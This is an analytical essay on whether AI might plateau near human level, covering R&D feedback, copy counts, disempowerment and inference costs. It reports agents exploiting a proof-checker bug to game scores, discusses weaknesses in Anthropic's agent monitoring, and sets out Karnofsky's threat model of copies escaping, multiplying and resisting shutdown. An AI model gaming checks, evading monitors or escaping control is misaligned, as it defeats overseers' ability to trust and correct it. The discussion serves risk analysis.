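Here r is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1%. Ability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The term u is the proportion by which one more point raises research effort, and s is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

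Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, and s is about 6.5 in Epoch's data. The condition then holds if u is above 0.15, meaning that each additional point raises research effort by at least 15%. That is about how much more effort it takes to gain the next point at the same pace.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point when spread over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point.

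However, the conclusion that feedback is too weak to sustain itself is fragile. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithms improving tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The average could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19%. But OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to internal coding AI grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

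An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose that training has two stages, each using half the compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one stage but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides some evidence for this. Its contributors achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. METR had six AI models try to improve a version that was already highly optimised, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

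Progress can continue even if self-improvement fades out, because developers keep adding people and chips. A hard ceiling is possible if better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme model in which ability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency (A). Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help, and ability stays at T² until developers get more compute. But the height of that ceiling depends on the supply of chips, not on human ability.

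### What mathematics shows

In 2026, AI systems began to produce mathematics that experts had not. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also list a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a standard assumption about how hard some problems are for computers), and hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch. They don't evaluate the results, which differ in strength. The proposed Aaronson–Ambainis proof and many of the manuscripts are written in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI has warned that its results not checked this way could contain errors.

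If even some of these results hold up, they are strong evidence against the simplest argument for a ceiling, that training on human data limits a model to what humans already know. But they fit the more careful version quite well, because in mathematics software can replace the human judge and there are no laboratory experiments to wait for. Genewein and colleagues add that AI's achievements so far mostly explore or combine existing concepts, whereas inventing relativity or quantum theory required new ones.

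Automatic checking can also fail. In one case study, a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but could not stop the others. A developer who trained models on the resulting scores would have rewarded cheating.

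### What a plateau near human level would require

AI is probably already better than most experts at some work that software can check. A plateau near human level would therefore have to occur in work that people must judge or that depends on slow experiments, such as management or much of medicine. Skills from mathematics and programming would also have to carry over poorly to this work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible, since AI might get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most jobs. But they also note that a narrow system could discover a more efficient way of learning, which might then help in all kinds of work.

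Developers would also have to go for years without finding a new design that learns well from sparse or unreliable feedback. Large groups of human-level systems would have to achieve little more than a single one, or compute would have to stop growing before anyone could run many of them. Any one of these conditions could easily hold, but all of them together are less likely to. They aren't independent, though, because a lack of good feedback would hamper both new designs and groups.

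A deliberate slowdown could cause a plateau without any of this. It is also the only general friction with a clear reason to arrive near human level, because AI could then replace large numbers of workers and governments would be under the most pressure to act. Local opposition already helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

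## What human-level AI could do if it never improved

If AI reached about human level and never improved, one system would be roughly as dangerous as one skilled person with an internet connection. But its developer could run as many copies as its chips allowed and start them all on the same day, whereas raising and training a person takes decades. The remaining risk therefore depends heavily on how many copies could run.

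### How many copies could run at once

A simple division gives the number:

copies = available inference compute ÷ compute per copy

Suppose a company has one million chips for running models, and each chip does 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If a copy needs 2 × 10^12 operations a second, the company can run 150 million copies. If a copy needs 100 times as many operations, the company can run 1.5 million.

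A leading company could plausibly have that many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. Some of those chips train models or run experiments. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference. The article's figures imply about 2.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, close to the number in the example.

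Compute per copy is much harder to estimate. To produce each token, a language model does about two operations per active parameter (a parameter it uses for that token). At 2 × 10^12 operations a second, a model with 100 billion active parameters can produce ten tokens a second. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 has between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. But a human-level model might be much larger, or it might need more tokens because it has to try many approaches and discard most of them. Either could explain a 100-fold difference in compute per copy.

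The article compares tokens with human work in two ways. It estimates that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, which would make the output equal to that of only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which assumes that each copy of an AI needs as much computation as a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers.

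All these figures cover only the tasks GPT-5 could already do. Newer models can do more, but they still fall short of a human employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave AI models work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

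Companies also run far fewer agents on their own research than these calculations suggest they could. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. That is one five-thousandth of the 150 million copies in the example. The figure excludes agents that Anthropic's customers run, so it doesn't measure how many agents the company could run on all its chips.

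The number of AI copies could keep growing after their abilities stopped improving. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's hardware capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, a company able to run 1.5 million copies could run almost 150 million three years later. Falling running costs could increase that number further. Both kinds of growth would slow if a chip shortage caused the plateau, but not if a lack of research ideas did.

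Basing the calculation on one company's chips may also give too low a figure. A commenter on the essay *Counting AGIs* argues that human-level AI would spread to most of the world's compute within months, because running it would earn more than any other use of the chips. A government or developer that feared theft might refuse to run its model on other people's servers, but the commenter expects this to delay the spread only briefly.

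### Whether numbers would be enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that human-level AIs could defeat humanity even if they never improved. He assumed that it takes 10^30 operations to train a human-level AI and 10^14 operations a second to run it. A company could then use its training compute to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, which is equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

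Karnofsky was fairly pessimistic about how much compute each copy would need, assuming 50 times as much as the more efficient copies in the example above. He still gets so many copies because he assumes an enormous training run. If a training run a thousand times smaller produced human-level AI that needed the same compute per copy, the compute used for that run would support only 300,000 copies for a year. A very large population therefore isn't guaranteed when AI first reaches human level, although developers could build towards one.

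Karnofsky argues that the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to use it more efficiently, and so increase their own numbers. He thinks that copies with human skills could defeat humanity if they came to rival it in numbers and resources and worked together against it, even if none of them was smarter than a talented person. He assumes for the sake of argument that they would want to, and leaves open whether any AI would try.

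Speed and coordination would make the copies more powerful than the same number of people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may respond too slowly for it to use all of that speed. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* compares the copies to a colony of simulated human brains that all have the same values and so could be extraordinarily good at working together. Human organisations, by contrast, spend a lot of effort stopping their members from stealing, quitting or rebelling. A person who commanded thousands of loyal copies could also avoid that effort, and would need fewer human supporters.

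A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* objects that a vast number of fast, perfectly coordinated copies already amounts to superintelligence. This is a fair point about definitions, and it roughly fits how Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence. But a developer could still assemble such a group even if each copy's ability stopped improving, so the danger would be the same whatever people called it.

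The same commenter's stronger objection is that someone will probably train a human-level AI long before it can run at a decent speed, and that for decades computers might achieve no more than human intelligence at a fiftieth of human speed. That seems less likely if human-level AI resembles today's language models, which write much faster than people. It could still happen if each useful answer took an enormous amount of reasoning.

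Another way to judge the danger is to ask why no person has ever taken over the world. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* considers whether each obstacle would also stop an AI with human-level planning ability.

| Obstacle for people | Would it stop a human-level AI? |
|---|---|
| Most people don't want to rule the world | Only if its goals ruled this out, and the essay assumes they don't |
| Great ambition is exhausting | Probably not |
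| Failure could mean prison or death | Perhaps, if the AI thought it would probably fail and lose what it could otherwise achieve |
| People are fragile | A single copy is easier to delete than a person is to kill, but many copies are not |
| People can't easily improve themselves | It could test changes on copies, but at first would improve itself no faster than human engineers could |
| Rivals take most opportunities | Yes, to a large extent, since other people and other AI systems would compete with it |
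| People depend on one another | It would still need someone to keep the power on and replace broken hardware |

The essay concludes that a human-level AI could be more or less dangerous than an individual person, depending on its circumstances. In the table, copying appears to be the most important circumstance. It makes the AI harder to destroy, lets it experiment on itself and might let it operate without human help, though that would also require robots, factories and power stations that AI could run alone.

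A commenter on the essay suggests that a lone AI would probably fail through accumulated bad luck. Suppose it faces a thousand obstacles and each has a 1% chance of stopping it. Its chance of getting past them all is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a thousand AIs each tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 4%. With 150 million independent attempts, success would be practically certain.

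However, copies of one model would not make independent attempts. They would share blind spots, so an obstacle that stopped one would tend to stop the others, and the first failures would alert people. Shared blind spots also reduce the value of numbers when copies pool their judgments. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, then averaging the estimates of n copies is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

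n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, a million copies estimating the same quantity are no better than two independent experts. Giving the copies different information would lower the correlation. The formula doesn't apply to work that the copies can divide up, such as searching a million files for a mistake. Large numbers would help much more with that than with deciding whether a plan was wise.

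Blind spots could hurt the defenders too. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic monitors its agents. Software screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A separate system looks for problems that develop more slowly. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of the most serious cases.

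This works only if the automated reviewers pick the right 50 cases. If they are built on the same model as the agents, they may overlook the same things. Human review would also be hard to scale up. With 150 million agents and the same rate of serious cases, people would have to review 250,000 cases a week. The company could hire more reviewers or, much more cheaply, raise the threshold for showing them a case.

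AI's dependence on human-run hardware is a better safeguard, at least at first. People control the buildings, the electricity and the supply of new chips, and they can switch servers off. Karnofsky doubts that this would be enough, because he expects that a large population of AIs could find places to run where people could not shut them down. He also expects that businesses would by then have built AI into much of the economy, which would make a general shutdown very costly. He doubts that competition between AI companies would protect people either, because AI systems on all sides might coordinate. That is a much stronger assumption than coordination between copies of one model, since systems from different developers could have different goals and some might report the others.

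Human-level AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe without superintelligence, because many copies could work quickly. The copies would need a lot of compute, a shared goal that conflicted with human interests, and enough time before people noticed and responded. A plateau would help most by making people quicker to notice and respond, since they could study the same kind of system for years. Keeping the number of copies low would help less than it seems because, as Karnofsky points out, a single escaped system could multiply if the world had plenty of computing power that wasn't yet running AI.

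### Harms without a hostile AI

Human-level AI could also weaken people's position while doing exactly what its users asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Because people can strike, emigrate or refuse orders, they have influence that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. When AI can do their work more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace them, and people lose that influence.

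The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens' work has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Losses in one area can also spread to others. For example, companies that earn most of their money through AI could use it to influence politics, and politicians who depended on those companies might then weaken the laws that protect workers. Eventually, people might be unable to regain control, even though no AI had ever disobeyed an instruction.

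AI that never improved beyond human level would be enough for all of this if it was cheap and widely used, but it would take a while. Even 150 million copies would equal only about 3% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age, although copies that ran around the clock would work more than four times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week. The effects could appear much sooner in especially influential jobs, such as those of officials, soldiers and journalists.

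Much depends on whether people would use their remaining power in time. Voters could tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds, or require human officials for certain decisions. AI assistants could also help citizens notice when a policy worked against them. But each replacement of a person with AI would save money for whoever made it, and no single one would be important enough to cause alarm. Kulveit and colleagues are convincing about these incentives, but it is less clear that democracies would fail to respond, because people would still have the vote long after they had lost much of their bargaining power at work.

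AI could also eliminate jobs without making society much richer. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects of automation. The displacement effect lowers demand for workers because machines take over their tasks. The productivity effect raises it because cheaper production leaves customers with more money to spend on other things that people make. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough for companies to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers it replaces. Their examples include self-checkout machines and automated customer service.

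Suppose a company pays $20 for an hour of answering phone calls. If AI does the same work for $18, workers lose $20 in wages while the company saves only $2. If AI does it for $2, workers lose just as much, but the company saves $18, which can create more jobs elsewhere through lower prices or new investment. If the AI also gives worse answers and wastes customers' time, even the $2 system might bring little overall gain.

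Prices alone suggest that AI is often much better than that. Epoch AI calculates that a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10. But this comparison covers only tasks the AI completes successfully and leaves out the cost of checking the work. AI could stop improving when it is good enough to replace people but still makes mistakes that cancel out much of the saving.

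Very productive AI might not protect workers either. The productivity effect helps them only if the new spending goes to work that people do. Acemoglu and Restrepo also emphasise new tasks, which have created jobs throughout the history of automation. But if AI is about as good as people at most intellectual work, employers could give it many of the new tasks too. Workers would then depend more on jobs that need physical skills, legal responsibility or a human presence.

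### How quickly societies could adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because new methods have to be turned into useful products and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines around them. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

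Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control during this time, and much human work to shift towards instructing and supervising AI. They recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and they oppose drastic measures such as letting only a few organisations develop powerful models.

Some evidence suggests that people can be a bottleneck even at a company that has adopted AI very quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the main constraint inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* connects this to Amdahl's law. Under this law, if people still have to do 10% of the work at their old pace, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

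Anthropic also imagines a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. By the same reasoning, the people in these companies could do no more than 1% or 0.1% of the work themselves. Companies could reach that scale by making AI more trustworthy or by checking its work less, and competition would push them to check less even if the AI never improved.

This is the main weakness in the argument of "AI as Normal Technology". The paper is probably right that adoption takes time, and a plateau would make adaptation much easier because regulators and employers wouldn't have to deal with a more capable system every few months. But slow change could still lead to gradual disempowerment. People would have more time to object, but they might still lose the important jobs.

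### What a plateau would improve

Safety research would benefit most directly. Researchers could study one generation of models for years, and their findings would not go out of date with the next release. They could also use the copies as assistants. The Next Web reports an experiment in which nine Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap on a safety research task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. That task had a numerical score, though. Agents would find it harder to help with questions such as whether a model is hiding its goals, where researchers don't yet agree on what would count as an answer.

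Some people therefore see human-level AI as an opportunity. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* describes them as treating it as "a relatively safe firehose of alignment data", but rejects this view because an AI that escaped with enough compute could still kill everyone. A plateau makes the hopeful view more reasonable only if developers can contain the AIs they study.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), governance, evaluation methods and education are struggling to keep pace with AI. If the technology stood still, legislators could write rules for systems they had already seen in use, and courts could decide who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Schools could find out which skills AI had made less valuable before changing what they taught.

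People would still have to use the time for these things, and at present most research compute goes elsewhere. Soni reports Anthropic's figures for a sample week in July 2026, when about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Both figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. A plateau would free some of the remaining compute if developers gave up on bigger models, but they might just as well use it to run more copies for paying customers or to look harder for a way off the plateau.

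The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a way to direct those resources. Policymakers would decide which kinds of automated AI research were dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would get incentives to move compute and talent into spreading existing AI more widely, making models safer, or preparing society for the risks. These options are not equally useful for safety. Spreading AI would give people experience with it and could fund the other two, but it would also increase the number of AI copies and make institutions more dependent on them.

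Outsiders would also need to know whether safety was catching up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure how far AI has automated AI research, whether this speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight keeps pace. Companies would have to cooperate, which they don't always do. According to the non-profit Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions about it.

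Political will may be the scarcest resource. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown by dismissing fears about AI as "a hoax", while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Passing new laws would probably be even harder during a plateau, because AI would seem less threatening and many people would conclude that the warnings had been exaggerated.

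How well people used the time would depend on why progress had stopped. After a deliberate slowdown, governments and companies would already have agreed that there was a problem and would probably have set conditions for starting again. After a market crash, companies would be short of money and might cut their safety teams. If progress stopped for technical reasons, nobody would know how long the plateau would last, and people might put off preparing until it suddenly ended.

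## What AI work costs, and what changes while it is expensive

The cost of running each copy limits how many human-level AIs there could be. It also affects who could use them and whether employers would save money by replacing people. Developers charge by the token, so published prices are a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. Models use very different numbers of tokens for the same task, and some attempts fail.

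### From tokens to finished tasks

Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both have list prices of $2 per million new input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) compares these models as agents working through an archive of scanned financial records. The average attempt cost $2.45 with Argon, $1.56 with Opus and $0.62 with Sol. Argon therefore cost more per attempt than Opus, despite having half its token prices, and about four times as much as Sol, which has the same token prices.

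Most of the cost gap between Argon and Opus came from the text they read. An agent works in many steps, and the model rereads the record of its work at each one. Developers give a large discount on text they have stored from an earlier step. Argon read about 910,000 tokens per attempt at full price. Opus read 3,000 at full price, plus another 150,000 that were charged for storage so they could be reused. Argon also wrote about twice as much as Opus.

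*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of running coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. When the model thought only briefly, stored text made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens but more than half the cost. Users can't easily predict the bill for their next attempt. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that token use varies widely between coding problems and between runs on the same problem.

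A cheap attempt may also be less likely to succeed. In one task from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the model had to fix a bug using only the original bug report. It succeeded 47% of the time with low thinking effort and 99% with high effort. A more structured description of the task raised the success rate to 99.6%, so the user could have either paid for more computation or spent time writing better instructions. On most of the study's five tasks, though, the model nearly always succeeded even with low effort, and more thinking would have wasted money.

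The cost of a finished task has to include the failures and the work of finding them:

cost per success = (run cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

Suppose each attempt at a task costs $40 to run and $30 to check. If half of all attempts succeed, a user needs two attempts per success on average, which cost $140. At an 80% success rate, the average cost per success is $87.50. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so the cost per success rises faster than the cost per attempt.

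The formula holds only if the check catches every failure, failures do no damage, and every new attempt has the same chance of success. The last condition fails when a model can't do a task at all, since retrying won't help. If the check misses one failure in ten, the user in the example accepts 55 of every 100 attempts at the 50% success rate, and five of those are wrong. The cost per accepted result falls from $140 to $127, so careless checking makes AI look cheaper than it is.

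Checking costs also limit the savings from cheaper computation. By the formula, if running the model were free, a success at the 50% rate would still cost $60, all of it for checking. When people do the checking, using more computation can save money. Suppose the bug fix costs $5 to run with low effort and $20 with high effort. If software can check the result for free, low effort is cheaper, at about $11 per success compared with $20. If a person has to check it for $30, high effort is cheaper, at about $51 per success compared with $74.

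### Whether high costs last

Developers have improved their models partly by training them to reason for longer before they answer. Toby Ord argues that this kind of progress has a lasting cost, because developers have to pay for the long reasoning with every use.

Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, is a very inefficient way to use compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that he based this view on two charts OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the model's score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the larger gain would therefore take 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much reinforcement learning compute. Epoch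 AI replies that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, that the charts contain few data points, and that better training methods can make the reinforcement learning curve much steeper.

Ord separately estimated what agents cost per hour of human work, using a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the budget per task. Raising the budget lengthens the time horizon a lot at first, but very little as the model nears its maximum. The hourly cost, which is the budget divided by the time horizon, therefore rises steeply near that maximum. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially from one generation of models to the next.

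Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that this method exaggerates the cost. To reach a model's longest time horizon, the budget has to cover the most expensive tasks the model can complete, which are often much longer than the time horizon. For example, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Redwood looked instead at successful attempts at tasks close to each model's time horizon. These cost about 3% of what a person would have charged, with no upward trend. Even when Redwood counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

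Redwood's figures are better evidence of the cost of a typical success, but Ord's curve is still useful for estimating the cost of pushing a model to its limit. Redwood admits that models may succeed mostly at the cheaper tasks of a given length. The 3% figure also excludes the cost of checking. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours at $100 an hour, and checking an AI's attempt takes two hours. Running the AI costs $30, or 3% of the $1,000 human price, and checking costs $200, so at a 50% success rate each success costs $460. That is less than half the human price, but 87% of it pays for human checking, which better chips won't make cheaper.

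Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that the cost of any particular ability falls quickly after AI first reaches it. Developers can use distillation (training a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one), train models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to reach the same score in December. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 after two years.

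Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in prices could slow. Very small models may never be good general agents, however well developers train them. Heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, and they do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may make useful AI look cheaper than it is.

Frontier models can stay expensive while older abilities get cheap. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found both trends in *The Price of Progress*. They estimated the cost of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens used by the lowest available token prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the frontier models of the day on these tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, about half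 of the measured progress came with higher spending, so a user with a fixed budget would have seen scores improve at about half the headline rate. The effect was much smaller in mathematics and software.

To find out how much of the price fall came from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which have less room for profit margins because many companies can offer them. After they subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware, about a threefold yearly improvement remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. Hardware improves more slowly: Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 from 2016, an average gain of about 1.5-fold a year from 2016 to 2025. If a lack of research ideas stalled AI, progress in algorithms might slow too, and costs would then fall at closer to the rate at which hardware improves.

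Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate an even faster decline in a more recent paper, *The plunging price of thought* (2026). They found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. That is about 13-fold a year, faster than the cost of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall using an index that covers the whole market. The index estimates how the list price of a token changes when capability stays the same, whereas the other studies mostly follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Between January 2025 and July 2026 the index fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. Existing models hardly changed in price, and the index fell because new models arrived that were more capable but cost about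 the same. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty is large enough to hide a drop of up to 17%.

The first version of Zhu's paper, in August 2026, also included a result for the price of a completed task. Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. Zhu had only one measurement of the tokens each model used per task, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they can't be used to test that study's result. Nobody has yet shown how fast the full cost of a success, including checking, is falling.

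The differences between these estimates become very large over several years:

| Source | What falls in price | Yearly fall | Time for a millionfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | A given level of benchmark performance | 13-fold | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 6 to 9 years |
| Genewein and colleagues | Compute for a fixed workload (projection) | 4-fold | 10 years |
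| Zhu | A token at a given capability | 1.7-fold | 27 years |

In their projection, Genewein and colleagues assume that hardware becomes 1.5 times as cost-effective each year and algorithms three times as efficient. Combined, that is a 4.5-fold annual improvement, which they lower to at least fourfold. At a fourfold annual improvement, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years and about $950 after ten. If the trend lasted only five years, the price would still fall to just under $1 million.

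They think one recent AI project, which found nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them, could become cheap. But they warn that more advanced AI may need much more compute, and that people competing against each other may need the newest models however cheap the old ones get. In ten years, someone who can afford today's best attack will probably face defenders who have had better AI for years.

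For human-level AI, the price of a fixed ability matters more than the price of the most capable system. If the first human-level system cost $500 for an hour of work, a fivefold yearly fall would bring this to $20 after two years. The evidence therefore favours Epoch AI on how long the expense would last, although its best data come from benchmarks and Zhu's broader index fell much more slowly. Ord's argument applies better to the most capable AI at any given time, which could remain expensive indefinitely.

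### How high costs would slow a takeoff

Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference compute, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the chips that trained it. The developer could instead run the same number of copies 100 times more slowly. Copies that would otherwise run at the speeds Amodei expects would then work no faster than people, and perhaps only a tenth as fast.

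The number of copies this leaves depends on the supply of hardware. In *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that these chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. If human-level AI needed 100 times as much hardware per agent as a frontier model, the chips could run only 330,000 to 1.7 million. That is as many workers as a very large company has, but too few to do a large share of the world's work.

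High costs would also interrupt a feedback loop. If an AI does work worth $60 an hour and costs $20 an hour to run, its developer can use the profit to buy chips and run more copies. If it costs $100 an hour, the developer loses $40 an hour on every copy. Ord therefore thinks there could be a period when human-level AI exists but costs more than people. Safety researchers could study it and policymakers could see it at work before it transformed the economy.

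High prices would probably slow AI use least inside AI companies, which might pay more for an AI researcher than for a human one if it got them to the next model sooner. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers were recently doubling their use of coding agents about every month, valued at the prices customers pay. High prices could therefore protect most jobs for a while without slowing AI research much.

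AI companies might also get around the cost of long reasoning by letting a model reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers immediately, and repeating the process. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that improved by learning from its own searches. The finished program had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it did not. Most of its advantage over people still depended on searching during the game, but training had turned some of the search into something like intuition. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models. If it did, high inference costs would be a short stage in a fast takeoff.

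Loss of control would be less likely if each copy needed more compute, because an escaped AI would need more hardware to multiply. In the earlier example of a company with a million chips, each chip could run 150 efficient copies, but only one or two that needed 100 times as much compute. A thousand escaped copies would need about 7 chips in the first case and about 670 in the second, which would be much harder to take over unnoticed.

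But if AI were expensive, using it for safety would be too. Developers already rely on models to read other models' transcripts. If a capable monitor cost nearly as much to run as the agent it watched, monitoring everything could almost double a company's costs. The company would be tempted to check only a sample or to use a cheaper monitor that misses more.

### Who could still afford to cause harm

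People have a financial reason to misuse AI if a success is worth more to them than it costs. Suppose a scammer earns $20 from each victim, each attempt costs 10 cents, and one attempt in a hundred works. Each success costs $10, so the scammer's profit would disappear if AI became twice as expensive. Now suppose a criminal group expects $5 million from breaking into a bank, and each attempt costs $1,000, with the same success rate. Each success costs $100,000, so the group would have a financial reason to try until AI became fifty times as expensive.

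High costs therefore protect best against crimes that need huge numbers of cheap attempts, and least against actors who value a single success very highly, such as a government that wants to steal military secrets or a terrorist group that wants a biological weapon. A terrorist group may not weigh the cost against any profit, in which case only its budget limits what it spends. Attackers may also spend less than legitimate users on checking the AI's work. A ransomware gang can easily tell when it has locked a victim's files, whereas a business may have to pay an expert to tell whether a legal contract is sound.

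Ord notes that inference compute, unlike training compute, can be aimed at particular tasks. A developer that makes a model ten times larger pays more for everything the model does, whereas a user can spend 1,000 times as much on one hard problem without spending more on the others. This could make more models dangerous, because someone who wants only the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon might be able to get it from a weaker model with a large budget.

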